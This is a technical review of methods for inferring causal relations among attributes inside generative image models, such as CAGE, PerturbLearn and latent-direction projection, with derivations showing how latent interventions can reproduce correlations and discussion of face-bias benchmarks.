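CAGE adopts three standard assumptions from the statistics of treatment effects. Unconfoundedness requires that no hidden factor influence both who receives the treatment and the outcome. Positivity requires that every individual could receive either treatment. The stable unit treatment value assumption requires that one individual's treatment not affect another's outcome, and that the treatment come in only one version. The requirement that individuals not affect each other is easy to satisfy because the generator makes each face independently, but a single version of the treatment is harder to guarantee. The same step towards "male" may square the jaw of one face and shorten the hair of another.

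Bose and colleagues add three requirements. A flat boundary must separate the codes with an attribute from those without it. The generator must make good pictures everywhere in the latent space, or the classifiers may react to visual flaws. And the classifiers must be accurate and calibrated, which means that an attribute is present in 70% of the pictures for which they give it a probability of 70%. Calibration matters a great deal because Δτ subtracts the probabilities of one classifier from those of another. An overconfident classifier will make the effects it measures look too large.

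They concede that nobody can fully test these assumptions on real data, but point to the good record of recent generators and classifiers. They also insist that any causal conclusion describes only the generator, even if it contradicts the training data.

### Two tests with a known answer

Before testing CAGE on faces, Bose and colleagues tried it on two artificial datasets whose causal structure they knew. Both tests used normalizing flows, which are generators in which every step is reversible, so the encoder is the generator run in reverse.

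In one dataset, each point on a plane comes from either a cluster of eight Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points) or a cluster of three. The choice of cluster is the cause, and the effect is whether the average of the point's two coordinates falls below a threshold. CAGE correctly found a GATE well outside the range for random directions and a positive Δτ.

A variation on this test is harder to interpret. The flow handles its input variables in a fixed order, so the researchers trained it once with the cause before the effect and once with the order reversed. Δτ was positive both times. They take this as a sign that a generator can learn an internal causal order different from the true one. It may also mean that Δτ doesn't detect the order in which the flow handles its variables.

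The other dataset, Morpho-MNIST, contains handwritten digits altered so that thicker strokes are brighter. CAGE again correctly identified thickness as the cause of brightness. However, when the researchers reduced the thickness, holes appeared in the digits and the background became brighter, so the average brightness stayed about the same. Under the rule used to create the data, a thinner digit should be dimmer. Bose and colleagues interpret the brighter background as an effect of thickness on brightness, and Δτ can't be used to refute this interpretation because it ignores the sign of an effect.

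### What CAGE found in faces

For faces, Bose and colleagues used StyleGAN2, pretrained on FFHQ and then trained for another 2,000 steps on 10% of CelebA-HQ, whose pictures have attribute labels. The latent classifiers were 90.0% accurate for gender, 84.8% for blond hair, 83.2% for goatees and 79.7% for mustaches, but only 70.8% for baldness, 65.4% for brown hair and 64.6% for pointy noses. They regard results for the least accurately classified attributes as less reliable, including the result that a pointy nose causes brown hair.

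Gender came out as the cause of mustaches, goatees, baldness, rosy cheeks and blond hair. For example, making a man more female also made his hair blonder, but making a man's hair blond left him looking like a man. Only smiling came out as independent of gender, although the two correlate in the training pictures. Gender has the most accurate classifier, and accurate classifiers are usually steep. By the geometry above, a steep classifier makes its attribute look like an effect, so steepness alone would not explain why gender came out as a cause.

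The researchers' conclusion about goatees doesn't fit their own description of the pictures. In one row of examples, adding a goatee changed the perceived gender. Changing faces from female to male, however, added no goatees. This suggests that goatees affect gender, but the researchers conclude the reverse.

The most surprising result was for age and baldness. Making faces bald aged them considerably, while making them older increased baldness to a lesser extent. So in this generator baldness causes age, which Bose and colleagues note contradicts what we would expect from biology. As with glasses and age in PGGAN, frequencies alone could produce this asymmetry, because most bald people are fairly old but most old people are not bald. By the same reasoning, however, mustaches should cause gender, and CAGE gave the opposite result.

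No one knows the true causal structure of StyleGAN2, so these results can't be checked against it. Bose and colleagues also ran three established algorithms that infer causes from observed data (LiNGAM, the additive noise model and DAGs with No Tears) on the classifiers' probabilities. The researchers think the algorithms largely disagreed because they make different assumptions.

### Asking people which pictures look real

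As a further check, they asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare pictures made by changing the inferred cause with pictures made by changing the inferred effect. Each comparison took one of two forms.

When both pictures start from the same face, say a man without a mustache, one is made by changing him to a woman and the other by adding a mustache. When both are meant to show the same result, say a man without a mustache, one is made from a woman without a mustache by changing her gender, and the other from a man with a mustache by removing it. Three people rated each of 100 pairs of pictures for every pair of attributes and form of comparison. The table gives the number of times, out of 300, that a rater preferred the picture made by changing the inferred cause.

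| Inferred cause → effect | Same starting face | Same intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender → mustache | 231 | 51 |
| Gender → goatee | 254 | 91 |
| Baldness → age | 281 | 56 |
| Gender → rosy cheeks | 183 | 97 |
| Gender → blond hair | 157 | 126 |
| Gender → baldness | 156 | 138 |

Raters mostly preferred changing the cause when the starting face was the same, but they preferred changing the effect when the intended result was the same. For blond hair and baldness, ratings from the same starting face were nearly evenly split. Bose and colleagues report average improvements of 66.7% and 83.3%, but these figures appear to be the shares of attribute pairs with a clear preference, four and five out of six. Averaged over all pairs, 70% of ratings favored changing the cause when the starting face was the same, and 31% did when the intended result was the same.

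The ratings are useful to anyone who needs believable pictures, but they are weak evidence for the causal arrows. Adding a mustache to a woman produces a face unlike almost any in the training data, while changing her gender produces an ordinary man. People would probably prefer the ordinary man whatever the generator's causal structure. When the intended result is the same, removing a mustache also changes much less of the original photograph than changing a person's gender, which leaves fewer chances for visible errors.

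### Building a graph from single latent numbers

CAGE handles one pair of attributes at a time, and its treatment is a direction learned from labels. *Causal Graphs Underlying Generative Models* (Hoffman, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2022) avoids both restrictions with an algorithm called PerturbLearn, which changes one number of the latent code at a time and checks which of many attributes have changed.

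The procedure encodes a real example, replaces one latent number with a random value from the usual range, generates a new output, and records the change in every attribute. After many trials, a Lasso regression (a linear regression that sets most of its weights to zero) estimates which attributes change with that number. Repeating this for every latent number produces a table of which numbers influence which attributes.

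To turn the table into a graph, Hoffman and colleagues assume that each attribute has a latent number. Changing that number changes the attribute and everything that depends on it. An attribute whose number affects no other attribute must therefore be at the end of a causal chain. The algorithm places such attributes first, removes them from the table, and repeats the search.

Suppose one latent number changes apparent age, gray hair and glasses, a second changes only gray hair, and a third changes only glasses. The algorithm first adds gray hair and glasses to the graph, with no arrow between them, and removes them from the table. The first number now affects only age, so the algorithm adds age above the other two, with arrows to both. If no latent number affects just one remaining attribute, the algorithm takes the smallest group of remaining attributes that a number affects and marks its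 members as confounded. Finally, it deletes any arrow that a longer path already implies.

Unlike CAGE, which uses latent classifiers, this method measures most attributes in the generated output, so every measurement involves the generator. It also doesn't use labels to choose what to change, and its output can include a confounder. But the arrows depend on the assumption about how latent numbers relate to attributes. If the number for age in the example produced wrinkles, gray hair and glasses through separate routes in the network, the table would look the same and the algorithm would still draw arrows from age to gray hair and glasses.

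Hoffman and colleagues tested the method on a generator of peptides rather than faces. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some kill bacteria. The generator used a latent code of 100 numbers, and the graph covered 17 attributes, including length, electric charge and toxicity. In the graph, basic properties such as length and weight were near the top, and complex ones such as toxicity were near the bottom. A standard algorithm applied to labeled peptides instead made toxicity a cause of length.

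They then used the graph to choose features for predicting how strongly a peptide acts against bacteria. The relevant features are the attribute's Markov blanket, which consists of its causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. In one test they learned the graph and fitted the predictor on synthetic peptides, then applied the predictor to peptides from bacteria. Using five features, made up of the blanket and the latent numbers tied to antimicrobial activity, gave an error of 2.65, compared with 9.65 for all 17 attributes. The full latent code did slightly better, at 2.44. But when they started from animal peptides and applied the predictor to plant peptides, the selected features did worse than all attributes, with an error of 4.25 compared with 2.86.

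Good predictions are also weak evidence for the direction of the arrows, because reversing an arrow between an attribute and its direct neighbor leaves them neighbors. In the published version, *Attribute Graphs Underlying Molecular Generative Models*, Hoffman, Das and colleagues (2024) use the more modest term "attribute graph" instead of "causal graph" and test the result on small molecules.

On a face generator, the algorithm's results would depend heavily on which numbers the experimenter changed. Each number in StyleGAN2's latent code affects many attributes, so the algorithm might find no attribute at the end of a chain and mark most attributes as confounded. The style channels would work better because they separate attributes more cleanly, although Wu and colleagues found no single channel for "young".

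### Later estimates of the same kind

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, estimate an average causal effect while training a GAN on CelebA and other data. They shift a chosen set of latent numbers by an amount δ and measure a concept in the output:

ACE = E[M(G(z + δ)) − M(G(z))]

Here M measures how strongly the concept is present, and δ applies only to the chosen numbers. The formula compares the altered image with the untouched one, whereas CAGE compares a step up with a step down. If the untouched face already shows the concept, a shift towards more of it can barely raise M, so the average effect will look smaller for common attributes than for rare ones. The formula measures the effect of latent numbers on a concept, rather than of one attribute on another, and has no counterpart to Δτ.

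Mohammad and Bayazıt count a part of the network as causally responsible for a concept if the size of this effect exceeds a threshold, and as spuriously correlated otherwise. This test concerns only the generator, so a link between glasses and age could pass it even though wearing glasses doesn't make people older. Their bias-aware training reduced the disparity between groups by 41%, but this figure doesn't show whether the effect estimates were correct.

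*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) looks for a causal graph inside diffusion models without using attribute labels. It trains sparse autoencoders with 5,120 features, only ten of which are active at a time. Causal discovery algorithms then infer which features influence which others, from one level of concepts to another, and a user can look up the causes and effects of any feature. But a graph of learned features doesn't directly show whether glasses and age affect each other. An experimenter would first have to establish which features correspond to glasses, and whether any feature represents age as a whole rather than wrinkles or gray hair.

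## Does moving along a learned direction show more than a correlation?

CAGE changes an attribute by moving latent codes along a direction that a classifier learned from labeled pictures. The people with glasses in those pictures are older than average, so moving along the glasses direction may also make faces look older. For the usual kind of latent code, a short derivation shows that the measured effect can exactly equal the correlation. The derivation is original except for its first step, which comes from Shen and colleagues.

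### Selecting codes and moving codes

Suppose the numbers in the latent code z are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let d_G and d_A be the latent directions for glasses and age, both of length 1, and let r be the cosine of the angle between them. Each code then has a glasses score g = d_G·z and an age score a = d_A·z, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shen and colleagues show that the covariance of two such scores depends on the product d_G·d_A. Here the covariance equals r, and because both scores have standard deviation 1, r is also their correlation.

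An experimenter who only selects draws many random codes and keeps those with a glasses score of t. Their expected age score is

E[a | g = t] = rt

An experimenter who intervenes takes any code and moves it a distance t along d_G. Its age score changes by

d_A·(z + t d_G) − d_A·z = t (d_A·d_G) = rt

The two answers are identical. If r is 0.38 and t is 2, the selected codes have an average age score of 0.76, and the age score of every moved code rises by 0.76. Someone who reads age from the latent code could therefore predict the "effect" of glasses without editing any faces.

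Moving the average face a distance t along d_G leads to the point t d_G, which is also the average of all codes with a glasses score of t. Every random code is the sum of a part along d_G and a part at right angles to it. The second part is independent of the glasses score and averages zero, so averaging the codes that share a score leaves only the part along d_G.

Real generators can come close to this. Shen and colleagues compared the cosines between their PGGAN directions with the correlations between attribute scores in 500,000 generated images.

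| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

They reasonably take the close match as evidence that their method identifies the attributes accurately. But the match also means that interpreting these interventions in terms of the latent space would tell us little beyond what the correlations show.

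### Many directions add the same glasses

The direction d_G is only one of many that raise the glasses score. Let u be a vector of length 1 at right angles to d_G, in the plane that contains both d_G and d_A. Moving a distance t along d_G and then tc along u raises the glasses score by t, whatever the number c, because u does not affect that score. The age score changes by

t (r + c√(1 − r²))

The change in age can be any number because c can be any number. The table uses PGGAN's cosine of 0.38 and gives the change in the age score for each unit of glasses.

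| c | Change in age score | Length of step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| −0.41 | 0 | 1.08 |
| −0.82 | −0.38 | 1.29 |

All four steps change the latent glasses classifier's score by the same amount. One of them makes faces much older, another makes them younger, and the one that doesn't change the age score is only 8% longer than the step along d_G. A step can also include movement in the other 510 dimensions of the 512-number code, which changes neither score but may change the picture in other ways.

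Each step along a learned direction causes the image to change. The experimenter makes the step and keeps everything else the same, so no confounder can explain the change. But the experimenter also chooses whether to describe the step as "adding glasses" or "adding glasses and making the face older", and the size of the reported effect depends on that choice.

One argument for d_G is that it gives the shortest step to a required glasses score. For Gaussian codes, the shortest step from the average face leads to the most probable code with that score, so the picture is more likely to look natural. But this also makes the step reproduce the correlation, because the most probable face with that score resembles the people who wear glasses. The shortest step depends on the coordinates, too. If an engineer stretched some axes of the latent space and adjusted the generator's first layer to compensate,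 the generator would produce the same faces, but the shortest step towards glasses would be different.

### Cholesterol, obesity and glasses

Medical treatments that can be carried out in several ways raise the same problem. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, gives an invented example about total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). A patient can reach a medium total with high LDL and low HDL, or the other way round. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 in one case and 0.1 in the other, so setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on the risk.

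They point out that a randomized trial would not reveal the problem. It would produce one number, and nobody could tell from the data that the number depended on how the doctors changed the total. Averaging over thousands of latent codes has the same weakness if every code moves along the same direction. A larger sample makes the average more precise but cannot show what moving along a different direction would have done.

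*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) works out the linear case for treatments that combine many components, such as education or calorie intake. The same algebra applies to latent directions. A policy that raises the total by one unit must divide the increase among the components, and its effect is the sum of each component's increase times that component's effect on the outcome. Here, the components are the 512 latent numbers, the total is the glasses score, and the policy is the step. Tsao and colleagues find that the effect is the same for every policy if the components affect the outcome in proportion to their weight in the total. In the latent space, this would mean that glasses and age share a single direction, so their scores would not describe two separate attributes.

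Economists usually cannot observe the components, but someone with access to a generator can see all 512 numbers and publish the exact step. The effect of *that step* is therefore well defined, even if the effect of "glasses" is not.

Researchers disagree about how precise a causal claim must be. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that studies of obesity and mortality do not pose a clear causal question because they do not say how people's body mass index would change. Different ways of changing it may lead to different death rates, even if people end up at the same index. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) objects that if causal claims had to be this precise, conditions like high blood pressure could no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists could study only interventions.

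Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, also rejects the rule. For Pearl, do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and changes nothing else except what responds to obesity. If a diet is used to change obesity, its side effects count as effects of the diet, not of obesity. Similarly, we can talk about the effect of tire pressure on how bumpy a ride is, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the air's volume, temperature or amount.

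On this view, the effect of glasses on age is what happens to age when only the glasses change. That is a sensible effect to measure, but it assumes a model in which glasses are a separate variable that affects other variables. Kocaoglu and colleagues' generator has such a variable, because it samples a set of labels before it generates the face. A pretrained GAN has only the code, so "leaving everything else intact" can mean several things. The effect is r if we hold fixed all coordinates at right angles to d_G, but zero by definition if we hold the age score fixed.

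### An intervention with a fat hand

A related fault is called a "fat-hand intervention", after a hand too clumsy to move only one thing. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines explains when an experiment shows that X causes Y. The intervention must act directly on X, must affect Y only through X, if at all, and should fully determine X. Scheines calls it fatal to causal inference if the intervention also acts directly on Y, because X and Y will then change together even when neither affects the other.

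A step along d_G is a fat-hand intervention if it also moves the code towards wrinkles. Comparing each face before and after the step doesn't solve this, because only the second picture has the extra wrinkles. If the unwanted effect comes through an attribute that a classifier can detect, such as gender, the experimenter can compare only the pairs in which that attribute stayed the same. This doesn't help if the step changes the signs of age directly.

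A fixed step also doesn't fully determine the value of the treatment. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish "hard" interventions, which override all other causes of a variable, from "soft" ones, which only add an influence. Assigning people an income is hard, whereas giving everyone an extra $10,000 is soft because people who had higher incomes before still do. CAGE's step is soft because a code that starts with a lower glasses score than the others still has a lower score afterward. This matters little for latent scores, because every code's score changes by the same amount. It matters more for probabilities, which barely change for codes far from a boundary.

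A step in latent code that affects age by a route other than glasses is not necessarily fat-handed. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) follows the philosopher James Woodward in arguing that if a variable consists of lower-level parts, an intervention can only reach it through those parts, so a route through them is not automatically a fault. In a generator, every change to the glasses goes through the code. The experimenter therefore has to decide which part of the change in the code makes up the glasses and which part is a side effect, and cannot do so from the glasses classifier alone.

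### The direction score depends on the classifiers

CAGE compares the effects in both directions, but in the Gaussian case this comparison can't show which attribute is the cause. Both effects equal rt when measured as latent scores, so a nonzero Δτ can come only from the classifiers that turn scores into probabilities.

In the earlier gender and mustache example, swapping only the lengths of the two classifiers' weight vectors reversed the inferred cause. The face in that example lay on both decision boundaries, where the classifiers' probabilities change fastest.

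Averaging over random codes makes the difference smaller but does not remove it. If both boundaries run through the middle of the codes, the average shifts are 0.35 for mustache and 0.30 for gender, down from 0.76 and 0.46. The difference also keeps the same sign at every step size. A difference in steepness would therefore also produce the consistently positive values that Bose and colleagues find when they plot Δτ against step size.

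The length of the classifier's weight vector depends on how cleanly the labels separate the codes and on the settings of the fitting program. If annotators labeled mustaches carelessly, the mustache classifier would be less steep, and mustaches would look more like a cause even though the generator hadn't changed.

Both possible arrows between two variables can also be wrong. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) discusses total cholesterol and heart disease, which correlate, so any model with only these two variables needs an arrow between them. The paper argues that neither arrow correctly predicts the effects of the interventions in its example. CAGE can't report this result, because it labels one attribute as the cause whenever it finds a significant link.

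### Reading the outcome from the picture

Using an image classifier brings the generator back into the measurement, but this helps less than one might expect when the steps are small. Let h(z) be the age that an image classifier reads from the picture made from code z. A standard theorem about Gaussian variables, Stein's lemma, gives

E[d_G·∇h(z)] = Cov(h(z), g)

The left side is the average effect of a very small step along d_G on the pictured age, per unit of step. The right side is the slope of the line that best fits pictured age against glasses score in unaltered random faces. The two are equal however nonlinear the generator is, as long as the age reading changes smoothly. The same holds for any other fixed direction.

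The lemma also implies that the slope in unaltered faces already measures a causal effect of a code's position along d_G on the picture. Drawing codes at random works like a randomized trial, because chance decides each code's position along d_G, independently of everything at right angles to it. It is still unclear whether that position should be called "glasses".

Pictures add information when the steps are larger. A beard may appear only after the code crosses a threshold, and a straight line fitted to ordinary faces would not show this. Pairs of pictures also show which faces changed. An average rise of five years could mean five years for every face, or 50 years for one face in ten and none for the rest, and the correlation does not distinguish these cases.

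Δτ can still be misleading when attributes are measured from the generated images. Suppose that each attribute appears when its latent score passes a threshold, that half of all faces are old and 4.5% wear glasses, and that the image classifiers never make mistakes. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.38, a step of 1 along the glasses direction raises the share of old faces from 50% to 65%, while an equal step along the age direction raises the share with glasses from 4.5% to 9.4%. Comparing these increases would lead to the conclusion that glasses cause age, but the only difference between the two attributes in this example is that glasses are rarer.

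Measurements from latent codes and images can also contradict each other. Shen and colleagues looked for an age direction among StyleGAN's intermediate codes w, which do not have to follow any fixed distribution. The age direction was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so an experimenter using a latent glasses classifier would have measured almost no effect of aging on glasses and concluded that the two attributes were independent. But in the generated images, faces gained glasses as they aged.

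The equality between selecting and moving also breaks down for such codes. If the numbers in the code have a covariance matrix Σ, selecting codes with a glasses score of t, measured from the average code, gives an expected difference in age score of

t (d_A·Σd_G) / (d_G·Σd_G)

for codes that follow a joint Gaussian distribution, while moving a code still changes the score by t (d_A·d_G). The two can have different sizes and even opposite signs. Any claim that a measured effect merely repeats a correlation therefore has to take into account which codes the experimenter moved.

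### What the random directions rule out

CAGE's significance test shuffles the treatment labels, which removes both the correlation between the attributes and any causal association. A significant result therefore means that the attributes have some relation in the latent space, which a correlation alone would be enough to produce.

The threshold is also low, because about 95% of random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine between −0.087 and 0.087 with any fixed direction. A cosine of 0.09 would usually pass, although one attribute's score would then account for less than 1% of the variation in the other's. Shen and colleagues report cosines for ten pairs of attributes in PGGAN, and four have absolute values above 0.087. One of these is the cosine between smile and gender, at −0.10, although they describe smiling as almost orthogonal to the other attributes.

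A more demanding comparison would use many directions that all add glasses equally well. The experimenter could discard those that produce unnatural pictures and report how much the change in age varies among the rest. Spirtes and Scheines recommend something similar for cholesterol, where the most informative answer is the full range of possible effects if we don't know how someone will change the total. If age rose along every direction that produced believable glasses, it would be hard to attribute the link between glasses and age to the choice of direction.

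### Gender and smiling

Bose and colleagues anticipated the objection that CAGE only detects correlations, and they offer two pieces of evidence against it.

The better example concerns gender and smiling. The reported smiling rates are 10.0% for men and 36.0% for women in the generated faces, compared with 14.2% and 32.8% in CelebA-HQ. Despite this correlation, CAGE found the two attributes causally independent. Likewise, in the example pictures, making faces smile more did not change their perceived gender, and turning women into men did not change their expression.

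This result does not fit the Gaussian derivation. If men and women were equally common, a gap between 10% and 36% would require a cosine of about −0.5, which would give a large effect and easily pass the test against random directions. So the learned directions in this StyleGAN2 do not reproduce every correlation in its pictures. This may be because Bose and colleagues learned the directions from encoded photographs, whose codes need not consist of independent numbers. Low accuracy probably does not explain the result, because the latent classifier for smiling was almost exactly as accurate as the one for mustaches, and CAGE did find a link between gender and mustaches.

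The correlation may be weaker than it looks, though, because the paper's wording doesn't make clear whether the percentages are shares of each gender or of all pictures. If they are shares of all pictures and two thirds of the people are women, then 43% of the men and 49% of the women smile in CelebA-HQ, compared with 30% of the men and 54% of the women in the generated faces. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 in PGGAN, which was also trained on CelebA-HQ. This fits a weak link in the photographs better than a strong one.

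Even so, the finding deserves some weight. A direction contaminated by other attributes will more often create a false effect than hide a real one, so a finding of independence backed by pictures is more convincing than a finding of dependence. But it covers only one pair of attributes, and it is not evidence that the pairs that appeared dependent really are. The mustache effect could still come from a gender direction that partly encodes mustaches.

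The other piece of evidence is a comparison between latent codes that already have an attribute and latent codes that the experimenter moved towards it. Bose and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was large for every attribute they tested, and they conclude that conditioning on an attribute and intervening on it give quite different results.

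The distributions would differ even in the Gaussian example, where the effect equals the correlation. Codes selected for a positive glasses score have an average score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. Moving all random codes by a fixed step gives scores with an average equal to the step and a standard deviation of 1, so no step makes the two sets match. The distance is large because selecting cuts off part of the distribution while moving shifts all of it. To test the link between two attributes, one would have to compare the outcome at equal treatment scores. In the Gaussian example, that comparison shows no difference.

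### The same arrow from both input orders

The derivation also suggests why Δτ stayed positive when Bose and colleagues reversed the order of a normalizing flow's input variables.

Both flows learned to reproduce the same data, so the correlations between attributes would be similar in both, and the classifiers would be similarly steep. A score that depends only on these correlations and the classifiers' steepness would lead to the same conclusion about both flows, regardless of how each computes its output.

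A simpler flow could help test this explanation. In a single-layer flow, the first output would depend only on the first latent number, while the second output could depend on both, so the experimenter would know the generator's internal causal order in advance. The experimenter could then reverse that order and recompute Δτ from the outputs. If Δτ did not reverse too, it would be measuring something other than that order.

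## Can the other attributes be held fixed?

Because many directions add the same glasses, an experimenter can choose one that leaves the age score alone. Shen and colleagues find it by subtracting from the glasses direction the part that it shares with the age direction:

d_G′ = d_G − (d_G·d_A) d_A

This operation is a projection, and they call an edit along the new direction conditional manipulation.

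Suppose a latent code has only two numbers and the age direction is (1, 0). With PGGAN's cosine of 0.38 between age and glasses, the glasses direction is (0.38, 0.925). Subtracting 0.38 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.925). Adding the original glasses vector to a code raises its glasses score by 1 and its age score by 0.38. Adding the new vector instead raises the glasses score by 0.86 and doesn't change the age score. Lengthening the new vector to (0, 1.08) restores the full increase in the glasses score.

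Holding two attributes fixed takes more care if their directions overlap. In PGGAN, the age and gender directions have a cosine of 0.49 with each other, and cosines of 0.38 and 0.52 with the glasses direction. Subtracting 0.38 of the age direction and 0.52 of the gender direction from the glasses direction would count the overlap between age and gender twice, and the age score would fall by 0.25. Shen and colleagues instead subtract the projection onto the plane containing both directions, which is 0.16 of the age direction plus 0.44 of the gender direction. The step then has to be 19% longer than the original to raise the glasses score by the same amount.

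In Shen and colleagues' PGGAN examples, faces tended to become male as they aged, and subtracting the gender direction stopped this. Holding age and gender fixed also let them add glasses without changing either. Changing gender while holding glasses and age fixed worked less well, because the hair in one picture blended into the background. They explain that hair affects gender, but neither of the two fixed attributes describes where the hair ends. They suggest training a background predictor and holding its score fixed as well.

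Projection did not help with StyleGAN's intermediate codes, because the age and glasses directions there are already almost perpendicular and projection barely changes the age direction. Projection guarantees only that the linear score for glasses stays constant, so faces still gain glasses as they age.

Projecting the age direction out of the glasses direction keeps the latent age score fixed, so testing whether glasses affect age requires measuring age in the pictures. If the faces still look older, the overlap between the two linear directions can't be the reason.

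### Grids of matched faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, extended projection to a list of attributes. To test gender classifiers on faces that differed only in skin color, hair length or gender, they used a StyleGAN2 pretrained on FFHQ.

Balakrishnan and colleagues began with 5,000 random faces. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each face for gender, facial hair, skin color, age, makeup, smiling and hair length, and also for how fake it looked. Shen and colleagues had taken their labels from a classifier, but Balakrishnan and colleagues used human ratings because a classifier that has learned to associate attributes would pass those associations on to the latent directions. They then fitted a linear model for each attribute to StyleGAN2's intermediate codes.

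Let n_k be the vector perpendicular to attribute k's boundary. Orthogonalization then produced, for each attribute j, a direction v_j perpendicular to n_k for every other attribute k on the list. Moving along the hair-length direction therefore leaves the linear scores for gender, facial hair, makeup and the other listed attributes unchanged.

To build a grid, they took a random code and moved it to a point z₀ on the boundaries for skin color, hair length and gender, where all three scores are neutral. Each face in the grid then comes from the code

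z₀ + Σₖ (cₖ / (vₖ·nₖ)) vₖ

where cₖ is the desired score for attribute k, and vₖ and nₖ have length 1. Dividing by vₖ·nₖ makes up for the part of the direction that orthogonalization removed. They used scores of −1.5 and 1.7 for skin color, −0.5 and 0 for hair length, and −1.75 and 1.75 for gender. Two settings of three attributes give eight faces.

Every grid starts from neutral scores, so faces in the same position have the same three scores in all grids, unlike faces moved by CAGE's fixed step.

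Balakrishnan and colleagues made 1,000 grids and had people rate all 8,000 faces on the same eight questions. With five ratings per question, the 13,000 pictures across both rounds required 520,000 ratings, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. The second round was needed because the generator did not always produce the intended attributes. In one grid, raters saw a man where the researchers had intended a woman. The researchers therefore used the raters' answers in their analysis instead of the intended settings.

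In the gender classifiers, errors depended on gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair but hardly on skin color.

### The beards and the earrings

Before orthogonalization, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, but afterward this effect largely disappeared. Orthogonalization made little visible difference to the skin-color edits, probably because the skin-color direction already overlapped little with the others.

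Lengthening a man's hair still often added a beard, even though facial hair was one of the attributes to be held fixed and its linear score did not change. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that either long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have facial hair, or their own method introduced the link.

The facial-hair direction may be part of the problem. It was fitted to ratings of men and women together, and the easiest way to predict a beard in that group is to predict whether the face is male. Such a direction would poorly distinguish men with beards from men without them, so a step could move towards bearded men without changing the score. Later layers of the generator could also be adding the beard in response to the long hair. To find out, an experimenter could fit a facial-hair direction to men only, hold that score fixed and lengthen the hair again. If beards still appeared,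 the generator would be the more likely source.

Changing dark-skinned male faces to female tended to add earrings, and one man who already had an earring got a larger one. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the ratings were complete. They hadn't asked the raters about earrings, so they can use the ratings to count the added beards but not the added earrings.

Orthogonalization can't control an attribute that isn't on the list. Each listed attribute rules out one direction of movement, which leaves hundreds in a code of 512 numbers. If earrings aren't listed, any part of the gender direction that produces them remains, unless it happens to overlap with the direction of a listed attribute.

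Holding listed attributes fixed can even make an unlisted one change more. Suppose the gender direction is (0.81, 0.5, 0.3), where the second number adds or removes beards and the third adds or removes earrings. Removing the beard part leaves (0.81, 0, 0.3), which raises the gender score by about 0.75 instead of 1. The experimenter has to make the step a third longer to get the full change in gender, and this increases the change in earrings from 0.3 to 0.4.

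Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding earrings to the rating form so that the next set of directions doesn't change them. This works for one attribute at a time, and only after someone has noticed the problem in the pictures.

### Adjusting for the ratings afterward

Ratings of the finished pictures also allow a correction by regression. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the model

yᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ + εᵢ

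where yᵢ is the outcome for picture i, xᵢⱼ records whether raters saw attribute j, and εᵢ is noise. Their outcome was a classifier's error, for which they used a logistic version of the model. An experimenter who is testing the generator could use apparent age instead. The coefficient βⱼ equals the average effect of attribute j under three conditions:

1. A linear model fits the data reasonably well.
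2. The model includes every relevant attribute, so there are no hidden confounders.
3. The model leaves out any attribute that attribute j influences.

Suppose that lengthening men's hair adds a beard to 40% of them, that a beard makes a face look five years older, and that longer hair alone has no effect on age. The men will then look two years older on average after the edit. The regression attributes those two years to hair length if the raters didn't record beards. If they did, it attributes five years to beards and none to hair length. It can separate the two attributes only because 60% of the men got longer hair without a beard. If every man had grown a beard, the regression could not separate them even with more data.

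The second and third conditions can conflict. Beards affect apparent age, so the model should include them. But if the generator draws a beard because the hair is longer, the beard is a consequence of the treatment and the model should leave it out. Depending on the question, the right answer can be the two-year estimate, which is the total effect of the edit, or the estimate of zero, which is the effect of hair length when beards don't change.

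Balakrishnan and colleagues face this conflict in their regression, which includes beards and makeup alongside gender. Its coefficient for gender leaves out any influence gender has through beards or makeup. The researchers acknowledge that an experimenter can never be completely sure that the conditions are met.

### Did annotators confirm that the changes were independent?

Two of the same researchers repeated the approach for face recognition. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) used the generator EG3D to make six faces from each of 100 starting codes, one for each combination of two genders and three racial groups. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 base faces, which gave 10,200 pictures. They changed age and expression by moving along latent directions, pose with EG3D's built-in control, and lighting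 with a separate network.

Nine people rated each picture for age, expression, gender and skin tone. Their ratings followed the intended changes well in all the demographic groups, which confirms that the treatment worked. But the attributes are independent only if the other ratings also stay level, so perceived age, for example, should not rise when only the expression changes. Liang and colleagues concede that their method can alter attributes it was not supposed to, especially when it changes several at once.

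Raters also judged whether pairs of pictures showed the same person. This is a broader check because a face with many unintended changes may no longer be recognizable. The raters generally agreed with the intended identity, but with a significant number of exceptions. Some of the disagreement may come from the raters rather than the pictures.

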